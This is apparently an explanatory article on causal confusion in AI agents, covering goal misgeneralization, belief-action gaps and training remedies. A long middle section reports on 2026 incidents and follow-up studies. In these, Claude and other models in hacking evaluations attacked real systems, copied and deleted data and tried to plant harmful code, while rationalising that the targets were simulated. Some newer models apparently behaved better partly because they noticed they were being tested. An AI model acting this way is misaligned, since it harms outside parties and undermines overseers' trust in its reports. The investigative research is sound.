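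Smith and colleagues suggest that several combinations of beliefs and goals may predict a language model's behaviour equally well, with no deeper fact about which one is correct. An observer can usually assume that an animal has drives such as feeding and fleeing, and use them to infer its beliefs, but it is much less clear what drives a language model has, if any. An investigator can still find out whether information changes the model's behaviour or only retraining does, which is usually enough to choose a remedy.

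### Minimax regret training

Developers can sometimes prevent these errors in training without deciding whether they are false beliefs or wrong goals. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a mouse looking for cheese that is usually in the top left corner of a maze. The proxy goal "go to the corner" works in most training levels but fails in the rare ones where the cheese is elsewhere.

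The ordinary training method, domain randomization, draws levels from a fixed distribution and maximizes the average reward. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1 and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of levels. A mouse that always goes to the corner then averages at most 0.01 less reward than the best policy. Training rarely finds the best policy, and if it stops within 0.02 of the best average reward, it may produce this mouse. Where the cheese is never in the corner, the mouse's average reward could fall short of the best by close to 1.

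The researchers' first theorem generalizes this example. Let α be the share of training levels in which pursuing the proxy can reduce the reward by more than C, and β the share of such levels among those met in use. In all other levels, pursuing the proxy doesn't reduce the reward. If training guarantees only that a policy's average reward is within ε of the best, and α is at most ε, training may produce a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly and falls short of the best reward in use by more than βC.

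In minimax regret training, an adversary chooses the levels where the agent has the most regret, and the agent learns to reduce it. Regret is the gap between the best possible reward on a level and the reward the agent gets. If the mouse always goes to the corner, the adversary will present only levels where the cheese is elsewhere, and the average loss can rise from 0.01 to as much as 1.

The second theorem guarantees that a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum will also be within ε of the best reward in deployment, whatever the mix of levels. The agent can see which level it is in, so an ideal policy has no regret on any level, and a policy within ε of that ideal has at most ε regret on any mix. The guarantee holds only if the adversary can find the worst levels, the agent can train on them and the reward is correct there. An imperfect adversary weakens the guarantee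 in proportion to its error.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three grid worlds: one with cheese in the corner, one with cheese that usually sits on a dish, and a version of the keys-and-chests task. They varied the share of revealing levels, in which the proxy and the true goal lead to different behaviour, from 0.001% to 10%. Domain randomization needed about 10% revealing levels in the corner and keys-and-chests worlds, and about 1% in the dish world. In earlier work, Langosco and colleagues greatly improved their CoinRun agents by placing the coin at random in only 2% of training levels.

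The adversarial methods generally needed fewer revealing levels. In the corner task, all of them worked when 1% of the levels were revealing. The most advanced one, ACCEL, stores levels with high regret and makes small changes to them. With exact regret values, it performed well in all three worlds at every share above zero that the researchers tested.

Calculating regret exactly requires knowing the best possible reward. When that was unknown, ACCEL estimated regret from the agent's highest score so far on a level. In the keys-and-chests task, the agent rarely scored well by chance when chests were scarce, so this estimate was unreliable, and ACCEL did worse than domain randomization. The adversaries also couldn't replay revealing levels that never appeared. When the share of these levels was zero, ACCEL succeeded only if its changes to other levels could create them. To use this method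 in the machine room, a developer would therefore need a simulator in which the lamp and the heat can vary independently.

### Predicting the goal from the training history

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, investigated which of several possible goals an agent learns. They trained agents to reach a coloured shape in a maze, such as a red cross. They first trained 12 agents on one goal each, then trained copies of these on any one of eight goals, which made 108 agents in total. They gave each agent a choice between two objects in 276 environments, one for each pair of 24 objects. Some objects had a colour or shape that no agent had trained on.

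Nothing in training specified how to choose between two objects, but the agents' choices were mostly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, with the probability of choosing A over B depending on the difference:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Scores based on three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs.

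Shape generally influenced the choices more than colour did, and the cross had the strongest influence. But colour mattered more for an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find a yellow line. When they offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem 89% of the time.

Goals from the first stage also persisted after the second. If both goals shared a feature, such as being red, the agent valued that feature more and learned less about the new one. Brown and Young explain these effects with a model called latent policy gradients. In a simplified version, each feature has a value, an object's value is the sum of its features' values, and training raises the values of the goal's features equally until the total reaches a target. With an invented target of 4, the values would be:

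| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Red diamond only | 2 | 0 | 2 |

After both stages, this agent would prefer a blue cross to a blue diamond, even though its most recent goal was a diamond. Red already provided half the required value when the second stage began, so the diamond's value rose only to 1.

In the full model, some features can be easier to learn than others, and training on one feature can change the value of another. Brown and Young fitted it to 298 agents, including some trained with a distracting object in the maze. It predicted their choices better than a version that used only the last stage of training. When they fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it also predicted the choices of agents with two. A version that left out the order of the stages did nearly as well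 as the full model, so order explains only a small part of the differences between agents.

The study used one network design, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, and trained each agent from a single random start. Its values could represent either what an agent wants or what it expects to bring reward, since both would produce the same choices. Even so, early goals persisted, so an investigator's list of suspected causes should include features of every goal the agent has trained on, not just the latest.

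## Testing whether an agent holds the belief it states

A language-model agent may not act on the belief it writes down as it works. Four incidents in 2026 led researchers to test this. In each, a Claude model that was supposed to be working in a sealed exercise entered real computer systems. Two of the models wrote that these systems were simulated.

An agent's belief that it is in a simulation is causal because it concerns what the agent's actions affect. In a sealed simulation, breaking into a company's database harms nobody. An agent that mistakes the real internet for a simulation has a causal model that omits the effects of its actions on other people's computers.

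### Four incidents and two explanations

Anthropic was measuring the hacking skills of its Claude models with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model gets a fictional scenario and has to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a target machine. Each model's prompt stated that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left access open. The prompt did not specify which systems belonged to the exercise. As usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards that block hacking in released versions.

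| Model | What it did | What it wrote about the systems |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | They were simulated |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's system | They were part of a replica of the internet; it later recognised a real company and stopped |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Copied a real company's user data and deleted some records | The company was real but part of the exercise |
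| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Took control of a stranger's machine and read one person's private information | They were part of the exercise |

Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four runs, bringing the total to seven. Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of work.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, covered the first three incidents and attributed them mainly to false beliefs. The prompt had ruled out internet access, and exercises of this kind often contain realistic details, so the models mistook the real systems they found for parts of the exercise. The company judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It also noted that the newest of the three models had stopped once it realised that its target was real.

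The July account already contained a reason for doubt. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing its software on the real internet would be a real attack and unacceptable. It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. The year was 2026, so real systems would have shown the same year.

In September, Anthropic revised its explanation and acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based on what they wrote. It now attributed the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model reads evidence selectively in favour of continuing its chosen course, and to recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing the task even when this could do harm.

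The same outside partner had built all four exercises, and The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* describes the incidents as a problem in the supply chain for evaluations rather than four independent model failures. Anthropic agrees that isolating the exercises from the internet would have prevented the incidents. But the configuration error that let the models reach real systems doesn't explain how they interpreted the evidence they found there.

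### Three ways to read a false statement

When an agent writes "this is a simulation" and attacks a real system, it may have made a sincere error. It may also have made a motivated one, in which its wish to finish the task shaped the belief. Or it may be indifferent, so that it would have done the same whatever it believed. These readings differ in what influences what:

| Reading | What shapes the stated belief | What strong contrary evidence should do |
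|---|---|---|
| Sincere error | The prompt and the evidence | Change the belief and, with it, the conduct |
| Motivated error | The course the agent has chosen, as well as the evidence | Change little, because the agent explains it away |
| Indifference | Any of these | Perhaps change the belief, but not the conduct |

A transcript alone rarely distinguishes the three, since all can produce the same sentence followed by the same action. Anthropic therefore used four kinds of test. It showed the evidence to fresh copies of the model, questioned the model in the middle of its task, reran the task with altered evidence and examined the model's internal activity. It tested only the first three incidents because it didn't find the fourth until August.

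### Showing the evidence in isolation

A model may miss the signs of the real internet because it can't recognise them. To rule this out for Mythos 5, Anthropic showed the outputs that the model had received during the incident to separate copies of it, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged that 79% of the outputs probably came from real systems. In its reasoning during the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled only three outputs, about 1%, as signs of the real internet. It had treated 72% as part of the simulation and ignored the question for the rest.

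So the model had the skill, but something in the context kept the model from using it. The cause may not have been bias. Unlike the copies, the agent had read a prompt that ruled out internet access, and a sincere agent should give such a prompt considerable weight. Suppose the prompt makes an agent 99% sure that it is in a simulation, and each sign of the real internet is three times as likely to appear on the real internet as in a simulation. After one sign, the agent should put the probability that it is on the real internet at only 3%. After five independent signs, the odds are 3⁵ to 99, which is a probability of 71%.

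Given the prompt, an agent can therefore be excused for dismissing the first few signs, but hardly for dismissing hundreds. The signs were not fully independent, since a designer who had copied one website convincingly might have copied the others too. Even so, an agent that keeps meeting such signs has good reason to reconsider, but Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether its surroundings were real.

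Another weakness of the comparison is that the copies had to answer the question, while Mythos 5 was busy with a task and mentioned the matter only when it chose to. The internal research model allows a fairer comparison. After its target machine shut down, it spent about 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) reasoning about whether the internet it could reach was real. In that reasoning, it read 31% of the evidence as real, 38% as simulated and 24% as ambiguous. A separate copy read 66% of the same evidence as real.

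That gap is smaller than the one for Mythos 5, and the evidence was mixed. The security certificates were genuine, but a well-known public data store was missing and some replies came back implausibly fast. When the researchers replayed the deliberation, the model again concluded that it was in a simulation 75% of the time, so it made this error regularly.

### Questioning the agent in the middle of its task

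To find out what an agent says when asked directly, an investigator can cut a recorded transcript at some point, insert a follow-up question and collect the model's answers. Anthropic did this throughout the Mythos 5 run, asking the model whether its actions might affect real systems.

Shortly after the model committed to publishing its software, at about action 70, it acknowledged a possible real-world impact in up to 88% of its answers. The share was about 60% until action 170, fell to 15% by action 250, and was close to zero when the model published the software at about action 1,400. The model had kept receiving signs that it was on the real internet, so a sincere observer should have become more worried.

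The answers also jumped to about 40% after the software running the exercise replaced the long transcript with a summary for the second time. Nothing had changed on the internet at that moment, so the stated belief evidently depended on how the context described the situation.

Two smaller effects point the same way. When the question came right after a dangerous action, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time, compared with 17% after other actions. When the researchers described the question as a private note that the operators would not read, the rate rose from 13% to 27%. This could mean that the model holds back its doubts when it expects people to read them. But calling the question private may also suggest to the model that the questioner expects a confession. Neither answer necessarily reflects the belief that guides the model's actions.

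The model's answers also contradicted each other. In one exchange, it put the probability that its target was real at 5%. When the researchers asked why it was going ahead anyway, it called the 5% a lazy hedge and lowered it to between 1 and 2% without any new evidence. When they challenged it like this in cases where it had admitted some possibility of harm, it switched to claiming certainty 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back only 7% of the time.

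An agent's reasoning is biased if it revises a probability because the old one was inconvenient, whatever it actually believes. The first answer was already damaging, because the agent had accepted a one-in-twenty chance of attacking a real system.

Leading questions can also make an agent look more self-aware than it is. The researchers told the internal research model that it had treated signs that its environment was simulated as decisive and explained away signs that it was real, and asked whether that was biased. The model agreed at least partly every time, and in 28% of its answers it also concluded that the environment was real. A sycophantic model might have agreed just as readily if the accusation had been false. The researchers could have tested for this by making the opposite accusation.

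### Changing the evidence and running the agent again

Researchers can intervene on what an agent knows by rerunning the model from an edited transcript, which they call resampling. Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from action 58, when it was exploring what it could reach, and from action 67, when it was about to commit to its plan. The researchers added signs that the internet was either real or simulated, then let the model take five more turns.

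| | No added evidence | Added signs of the real internet |
|---|---|---|
| Its reasoning notes that the internet may be real (action 67) | about 11% | about 88% |
| It acts outside the exercise (action 67) | about 45% | about 45% |
| It acknowledges possible real-world impact when asked (actions 58 and 67 together) | 10% | 17% |

With the added signs, the model mentioned the danger far more often and carried on at the same rate (top two rows). This looks like indifference, but the model's belief may have barely changed, because the rise from 10% to 17% in the bottom row is within the margin of error. If so, a sincere agent would also have carried on at the same rate.

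A sincere agent might also act recklessly on its beliefs because its threshold for stopping is unreasonably high. If it stops only when it is 95% sure that its target is real, it will behave the same way at 10% and at 60%.

The researchers then inserted an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica. After reading it, the model never published its software by the original route, although in 22% of the reruns it looked for a simulated way to publish it. An agent that was fully indifferent to whether the host was real would have had no reason to stop or to prefer a simulated target. However, such an explicit statement may work partly as an instruction. A reminder of which systems were in scope could also stop the model, though less reliably after a few more turns.

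Resampling made July's good news about the internal research model less reassuring. The researchers reran the model from the point where it had recognised a real company and stopped, and it stopped within ten further actions in only 5.5% of the reruns. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each stretch of ten actions, it would have had a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions. If the chances were not independent, it might have continued indefinitely.

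When the researchers gave the company a fictional name, the model never stopped. They also wrote the beginning of its reasoning themselves. The model always stopped when they wrote that the situation was real, never when they wrote that the internet was simulated, and 14% of the time when the text was neutral. The model's conduct therefore depends on the conclusion in its reasoning, but the experiment doesn't show that the model would have reached that conclusion itself.

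The same method revealed a different false belief in Opus 4.7. This model knew that its target was real, and it confirmed this in 89% of its answers to follow-up questions. It had assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it could reach the company's website and the name nearly matched that of the fictional target. The researchers tried adding evidence about each question separately:

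| Added to the transcript | Any contact with the real site | Contact that went beyond reading |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% | 21% |
| A record of a long-established business | 67% | 17% |
| A notice on the site that access is not permitted | 23% | 2% |
| A note to the model that access is prohibited | 0% | 0% |

Opus 4.7 already accepted, correctly, that its actions affected a real company, so further proof of this changed little. It was wrong about whether anyone had authorised those actions, and evidence about permission changed a great deal. A test that varied only the realism of the target would have missed this mistake.

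This makes Opus 4.7 look like the most sincere of the three, but it was also careless. It questioned who owned the site or who had authorised the attack in only 1.5% of the reruns. When the researchers asked what the system was, it gave an average probability of 25% that the system it was attacking belonged to a real company with no connection to the exercise.

All these reruns start from a transcript in which the model is already pursuing its plan, so some of the bad conduct may only be the model continuing what it had started. Another language model made up the replies in the longer reruns, and language models also did most of the grading. Comparisons between conditions are therefore more trustworthy than any single rate.

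### Looking for an unstated belief

If a model writes one thing and represents another, its internal activity might show the mismatch. Anthropic examined this activity with two tools. A natural language autoencoder turns a piece of the activity into a short written description. The "template lens" measures how closely the activity resembles the average activity that precedes a given word.

The template lens detected signs of words such as "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in matched text. The autoencoder's descriptions indicated that the environment was real at 44 of the 234 actions (19%) where the model called it simulated, though nothing in the surrounding text raised that possibility.

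These signals are weak evidence. The autoencoder's output is sometimes fabricated, and the 19% is hard to interpret without knowing how often it outputs "real" for a model in an actual simulation. A model that considers two explanations may also represent both without believing the one it rejects.

The researchers also looked for signs that Mythos 5 was rationalising. They found a stable signal of this in 103 (4%) of 2,430 answers in which the model called its actions harmless. One description included the phrase "building a justification for continuing", but the model was writing such a justification, so the description may only summarise the text.

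The test of the internal research model had a better control. In 210 answers, the model said that it would not attack a real target and then continued anyway, usually reasoning that the targets were simulated. Ten of these answers contained a stable signal of rationalisation. The answers in which the model accepted that the targets were real and stopped contained no reliable signal. Ten answers are still too few to settle whether the model really believed its targets were simulated.

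### When the answer and the conduct disagree

Outside investigators had a chance to run similar tests after a separate incident. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately enabled. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it tried to get harmful code into a real person's software project and called the people it was deceiving "personas".

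Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, stopped the recorded run just before the model submitted its code. They edited the summary the model would continue from, inserting up to 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the project's owner was a real person outside the exercise. They then either let the model continue with simulated replies or asked it about the owner.

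With about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16 edits, it still attacked in every observed run. With an added section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs.

This is better evidence of a split between what the model says and what it does than the earlier resampling results, because here the edits clearly changed the model's answers. The split also appeared in models other than Mythos 5. Six of the seven models in the comparison, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, often attacked under conditions where they said an attack would cause real harm. But the size of the effect depended on the question. When the question was only whether the owner was real, just three models showed a clear gap: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

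A model that answers a question correctly when asked may never consider it while working on a task. Järviniemi and colleagues found explicit reasoning about harm in only 11 to 57% of the runs in which a model attacked, depending on the model. In the other attacks, the model may not have considered harm at all, which is closer to indifference than to a false belief.

The researchers also examined the arguments models gave for claiming that the owner was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the owner was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument and found that Mythos 5 used them more often than any other model they tested, including less capable ones from the same company. Every invalid argument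 they saw supported the conclusion that let the model continue.

Järviniemi and colleagues take this as a sign of motivated reasoning, their term for what Anthropic calls biased reasoning. The one-sidedness is weaker evidence than it looks, because the owner was a real person, and even a careless but sincere model would have needed bad arguments to conclude otherwise. A more telling experiment would give the model a task that it could finish only if its surroundings were real. A biased model should then argue that they are real, while a model that had learned to expect simulations should still conclude that they are simulated.

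### A measure of the gap between belief and action

The AISI experiments compare an agent's answers with its conduct, but they do not measure how far an action departs from the best one given the agent's beliefs. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this gap in a much simpler setting in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*. GPT-OSS-20B had to fetch a key and open a door to reach a goal in the kind of text grid that Arghal and colleagues had used. The study covers 200 runs with 3,194 decisions.

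The researchers used probes to estimate how likely the model thought each possible state of the grid was. They also inferred from the model's choices how much it valued each state. Let q be the estimated belief and V(s, a) the value of the state that action a leads to from state s. The belief-action gap is the expected value that the agent gives up by taking action a instead of the best action under its own belief:

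gap = max over a′ of E_q[V(s, a′)] − E_q[V(s, a)]

Suppose an agent gives a 30% probability to the door being open. Heading for the door is worth 1 if it is open and 0 if not, while fetching the key is worth 0.6 either way. Heading for the door therefore has an expected value of 0.3, and an agent that does so has a gap of 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. The gap does not depend on whether the door is actually open, because it measures inconsistency between the agent's stated belief and its action, not error in the belief.

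Reasoning brought the model's actions more into line with its estimated beliefs but did not make those beliefs more precise. The average gap was 0.467 when the researchers made the model choose before reasoning and 0.268 when it chose afterward. After reasoning, the probes' accuracy fell from 100% to 89.5% on whether the agent held the key, and from 34.8% to 13.1% on the agent's exact position in the grid.

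The absolute size of the gap means little, because the inferred values predicted only 29.2% of unseen actions before reasoning and 45.2% after, when guessing among four moves would get about 25%. Each condition also had its own fitted values, so part of the change may come from the estimates.

Okcu and colleagues' other findings do not depend on the inferred values. The researchers interrupted the model's reasoning at many points and made it choose a move. Its preferred move typically settled about halfway through the reasoning. When the text stated a decision explicitly, the preference had nearly always settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens. Reasoning that came after the preference settled can't have produced the choice, although it might still have changed it.

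They also asked the model about the state of the grid as it reasoned. The model's preferred move changed 682 times, but only 14 of those changes came with a switch between right and wrong answers on any of six facts about its current state. In three examples, it correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into the wall.

Adding a sentence to the model's reasoning saying that its second-choice move was correct switched its preference to that move every time its original preference for its first choice was below 70%, and 62.5% of the time when it was at least 95%. A neutral sentence changed the preference in 9.6% of cases. Pushing the model's internal activity towards a chosen move worked only 3.6% of the time, no better than a random push of the same size.

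This suggests some caution in interpreting the result from the internal research model, which always stopped when researchers wrote into its reasoning that the situation was real. The inserted sentence may have changed the model's belief about the world or steered its next action directly. However, a grid with a key and a door is very different from a day of hacking, and GPT-OSS-20B is a small model from 2025.

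### Replaying the incidents with newer models

Anthropic also placed newer models at the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, and sampled one turn each time. Opus 5 declined to proceed every time and Mythos 5.1 about 85% of the time, compared with 23% for Mythos 5. But at a similar point in the internal research model's transcript, Opus 5 almost always continued.

In a full simulation of such an exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. The newer models did so only after stating that their environment was fake. They were right, so the test can't show whether they would have believed the same thing on the real internet.

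Järviniemi and colleagues met this difficulty in their own set of 100 simulated scenarios. GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider in 32% of runs, compared with 60% for Mythos 5, but in 89% of its runs it stated that the replies it received were fabricated. The newer Claude models rarely or never tried to deliver the code, but they also suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment. Their restraint may come from better values or from noticing the test. The researchers advise evaluators to treat harmful conduct as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model states that it is in a simulation, because Mythos 5 also stated this when it was not in one.

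### Sincere, motivated or indifferent

Sincere error explains how the runs began, because every prompt ruled out internet access and a model could understandably mistake the first real system it met for part of the exercise. Sincere error remains a reasonable explanation of what Opus 4.7 did, though the model was also careless about permission. The internal research model at least tested its surroundings, admitted its bias and stopped once it recognised that a company was real, but it tended to interpret what it found in the way that let it continue.

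Sincere error is not enough to explain Mythos 5's behaviour. The model could recognise the evidence, admitted the danger less often as its plan advanced, and lowered its estimate when someone pointed out what the estimate implied. Motivated error fits all of this. It is doubtful whether the model ever knew the truth while writing the opposite, because the only direct evidence comes from the interpretability results, which are weak. Anthropic found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

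There is also some evidence that the model was indifferent to whether its environment was real. In five places, Mythos 5 remarked that its next step would work whether the environment was real or simulated, although never while it was considering a harmful act. It was not completely indifferent in that run, because a plain notice stopped it. The AISI experiment comes closer to showing complete indifference. The most likely explanation is a mixture in which the model leaned towards the convenient belief and changed its behaviour only when it was nearly certain of the inconvenient one.

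Independent investigators may be able to narrow this down. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript and signed an agreement that gives METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, wide access to transcripts and staff for at least eight weeks. METR had published no findings on the four incidents by early December 2026. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the company's claims about misalignment, but they worked only from its internal risk report of August, without the access that the new agreement provides.

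## Correcting false causes in training

More data of the kind that taught an agent a false cause won't correct it, so every remedy adds something the data lack: an explanation, a trial, a new situation or an assumption about where the correlation comes from. The choice depends mostly on what the trainer has:

| The trainer has | Remedy | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| An expert who can explain | Have the expert mark what matters | The expert marks everything relevant |
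| An expert who can answer questions | Ask what to do in revealing situations | The expert can judge situations the learner got into |
| An environment with a reward | Run policies that use different inputs | Trial runs are safe |
| Control over the starting state | Hide inputs with no link to that state | The expert follows one rule throughout |
| Only recordings | Use older history to filter out hidden noise | The noise fades within a known time |

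### An expert who can explain

In CIVIL, a method by Dai and colleagues, a teacher shows the robot what matters while demonstrating the task. The teacher sticks small printed markers on some of the relevant objects, such as the coffee cup, and names others aloud. Software finds these objects in the camera image and blacks out everything else.

The robot then learns in two stages. In the first, one network learns to extract features, including the markers' positions, from the blacked-out images, while a policy learns to turn those features into the teacher's movements. In the second, another network learns to produce the same features from the full images, so the finished robot needs neither markers nor spoken instructions.

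This works only if teachers mark the right objects. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that people may forget an essential object or mention an irrelevant one. If a teacher forgot the indicator light on the coffee machine, the first stage of training would hide it from the robot.

Ten people taught a robot to put a cup under a coffee machine, spending five minutes with CIVIL and five minutes giving ordinary demonstrations. Placing markers took time, so they gave about 9 demonstrations with CIVIL and 11 without. The researchers pooled the demonstrations and trained each robot on about seven minutes' worth. The CIVIL robot succeeded in more than 77% of tests, compared with about 40% for the robot trained with ordinary behavioural cloning.

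Some of this improvement may come from more precise movement rather than a better understanding of what matters. The cup always started in the same place, yet the ordinary robot failed to pick it up in 48% of tests, compared with 15% for CIVIL.

In a simulated task, the demonstrations showed a red block only at the left or right of a table. After 120 demonstrations, CIVIL almost always picked up the block from the middle, while the other methods succeeded less than 20% of the time. But CIVIL had also trained on labelled images of the block in random positions, so knowing which object mattered was not its only advantage.

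### An expert who can answer questions

People can usually say what they would do in a situation, even when they can't list what they respond to. In DAgger, a method from 2011, the learner acts, an expert gives the right action for the states it reaches, and these answers are added to the training data. The cloned driver would soon meet a pedestrian while its brake light was off, and the expert's answer, "brake", would contradict the rule of braking only when the light is on. DAgger needs no list of suspected causes, but the expert also has to answer for states where the learner is already right.

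De Haan and colleagues reduce the number of questions by preparing a policy for every possible set of causes. Each of n inputs either influences the expert's action or doesn't, so there are 2ⁿ candidate graphs. A list G of n ones and zeros describes each graph, with a one for every input that counts as a cause. A single network covers them all:

action = f(X × G, G)

Multiplying the inputs X by G sets the excluded ones to zero. The network also receives G itself, so it can distinguish an excluded input from one that really is zero. Each training example comes with a random G, and the network learns to predict the expert's action from the remaining inputs. After training, choosing a G gives a policy that uses only the inputs G includes.

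The search for the right G has three steps when an expert is available:

1. Let a mixture of the policies act, and record the states it reaches.
2. Find the states where the policies disagree most, and ask the expert what to do there.
3. Choose the graph whose policy best matches the answers.

When a pedestrian is in the road and the brake light is on, a policy that responds only to the pedestrian and one that responds only to the light both brake. If the light is off, only the first policy brakes, so one answer from the expert about what to do then is more informative than any number of frames where the policies agree.

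### An environment to act in

De Haan and colleagues' other search can be used when no expert is available or when it would be too dangerous to put one in the learner's situations. It runs the policies and compares their returns (the total reward in each episode), without having to identify which action earned the reward.

MountainCar, with the previous action added, has three inputs and therefore eight graphs. Suppose that one episode with each graph gives these returns, where −200 is the worst possible:

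| Inputs the policy uses | Return |
|---|---|
| None | −200 |
| Position | −190 |
| Velocity | −150 |
| Previous action | −200 |
| Position and velocity | −120 |
| Position and previous action | −190 |
| Velocity and previous action | −180 |
| All three | −170 |

With only eight graphs, the trainer could simply choose the best. For longer lists, the search gives each input a weight and assumes that the weights add up:

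return ≈ b + w₁G₁ + w₂G₂ + w₃G₃

When every graph has had one episode, each weight is the average return with the input minus the average without it:

Position: −167.5 − (−182.5) = 15

Velocity: −155 − (−195) = 40

Previous action: −185 − (−165) = −20

The final policy uses the inputs with positive weights, position and velocity. The search can find this policy without trying every graph. After each episode, it recalculates the weights, then includes each input in the next graph with probability 1/(1 + e^(−w/τ)), where w is the input's weight and a larger τ means more exploration. With τ = 20, it would include position 68% of the time, velocity 88% and the previous action 27%.

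In the experiments, this search found the true causes in MountainCar and Hopper within tens of episodes. GAIL, an imitation method that compares the learner's whole runs with the expert's, needed about 1,500 episodes to do as well on Hopper. GAIL did not suffer from causal confusion, so a trainer who can easily run that many episodes in simulation may not need to search for causes.

The expert-query search also found the true causes in both tasks and earned more reward than DAgger did with the same number of queries. DAgger needed hundreds of queries in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper to reach similar rewards.

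### Where the search stops scaling

The Atari games were harder because a screen has thousands of pixels, and no single pixel is a cause. De Haan and colleagues first trained a network to compress each screen into 30 numbers for Pong and Enduro and 50 for UpNDown. Thirty inputs give about a billion possible graphs, and fifty give about 10¹⁵. The weighted sum requires estimating only 31 or 51 numbers, but it can be wrong when the usefulness of one input depends on another. For example, the brake light may help a policy that can't see pedestrians and harm one that can, and a single weight can't represent both effects.

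Even so, the search based on returns improved the imitators in all three games. In Pong and UpNDown, it matched an imitator that used the same compression but never saw the symbol for the previous action. The compression lowered performance somewhat. Searching by expert queries did not work in these games, probably because agreeing with the expert is an imperfect measure of how well a policy will score.

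Both searches also need causes and nuisance variables to be in separate inputs. When the researchers mixed MountainCar's three inputs so that each number combined all three, the return after 30 episodes of trial runs fell from −137 to −145, and the return after 20 expert queries fell from −140 to −165.

### The advantage function

A reinforcement learning agent already has an environment to act in, but policy confounding can hide the evidence it needs to correct a false belief. The main test in *Breaking Habits* is a corridor with positions numbered 0 to 6. The agent starts at position 2 and has to collect a key at the beginning of the corridor, then open a door at the end. It earns a reward of 1 for opening the door and nothing for reaching it without the key. After some training, the agent always has the key when it reaches position 6, so it may stop checking for the key and move right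 whenever it is there.

Policy-gradient methods make an action more likely in proportion to a number that measures how well it turned out. That number can be the action's value, meaning the total reward that follows. It can also be the advantage, which is the value minus the average the agent expects in its situation. For an agent that considers only its position, the numbers at position 6 are:

| Move | Value | Advantage if the agent picks the best action 50% of the time | Advantage if it does so 90% of the time |
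|---|---|---|---|
| Right, with the key | 1 | 0.305 | 0.006 |
| Right, without the key | 0 | −0.695 | −0.994 |

Training on values reinforces moving right every time the agent has the key and never discourages it when the key is missing. With training on advantages, as the agent gets into the habit of moving right, arriving with the key has almost no effect on the policy, while a single arrival without it strongly discourages moving right. The network can fit both cases only if its policy depends on whether the agent has the key.

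More generally, *Breaking Habits* proves that:

advantage = (1 − P) × (value − average value of the alternatives)

P is the probability of this combination of situation and action among all combinations that look the same to the agent. A combination that occurs nearly every time therefore gets an advantage close to zero.

With unlimited data, the two methods would change the policy in the same way on average. They differ in practice because each update uses a limited batch, which may contain no example of arriving without the key.

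The paper tested this by training ten agents per condition in the key corridor, the Frozen T-Maze and Diversion. Those trained on advantages did well even when the test forced them off their usual routes, while those trained on values did badly. However, most versions of PPO rescale the advantages in each batch to a standard size, which makes small advantages large again. This rescaling removed the benefit, which may explain why Suau and colleagues' earlier PPO agents failed in the icy maze.

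Training on advantages doesn't guarantee that an agent will learn the true causes. All three environments are small and designed to produce policy confounding. In the T-Maze, the agents trained on advantages also kept taking more varied routes, so some of their robustness may come from continued exploration.

### What wider exploration costs

An agent that acts less predictably sees more of the revealing cases but does its job worse. In the key corridor, an agent that picks the best action half the time lacks the key on 16.8% of its visits to position 6. This falls to 1.8% for an agent that picks the best action 70% of the time, and to less than 0.1% at 90%. But going back for the key from position 6 is worth only 0.038 to the agent that picks the best action half the time, compared with 0.759 to the one that picks it 90% of the time.

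The number of attempts needed rises quickly for situations far from the agent's usual route. If a random action takes an agent off its route on 5% of steps, a situation that requires three such steps in a row will occur about once in 8,000 attempts (0.05³). These attempts use only computing time in a game, but each one may do damage in a car or on a company's servers.

Larger batches are safer because they make each update more likely to include a rare case and don't change how the agent acts. In the key corridor and Diversion, they helped agents trained on values, but they made little difference in the T-Maze.

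### A starting state the trainer can set

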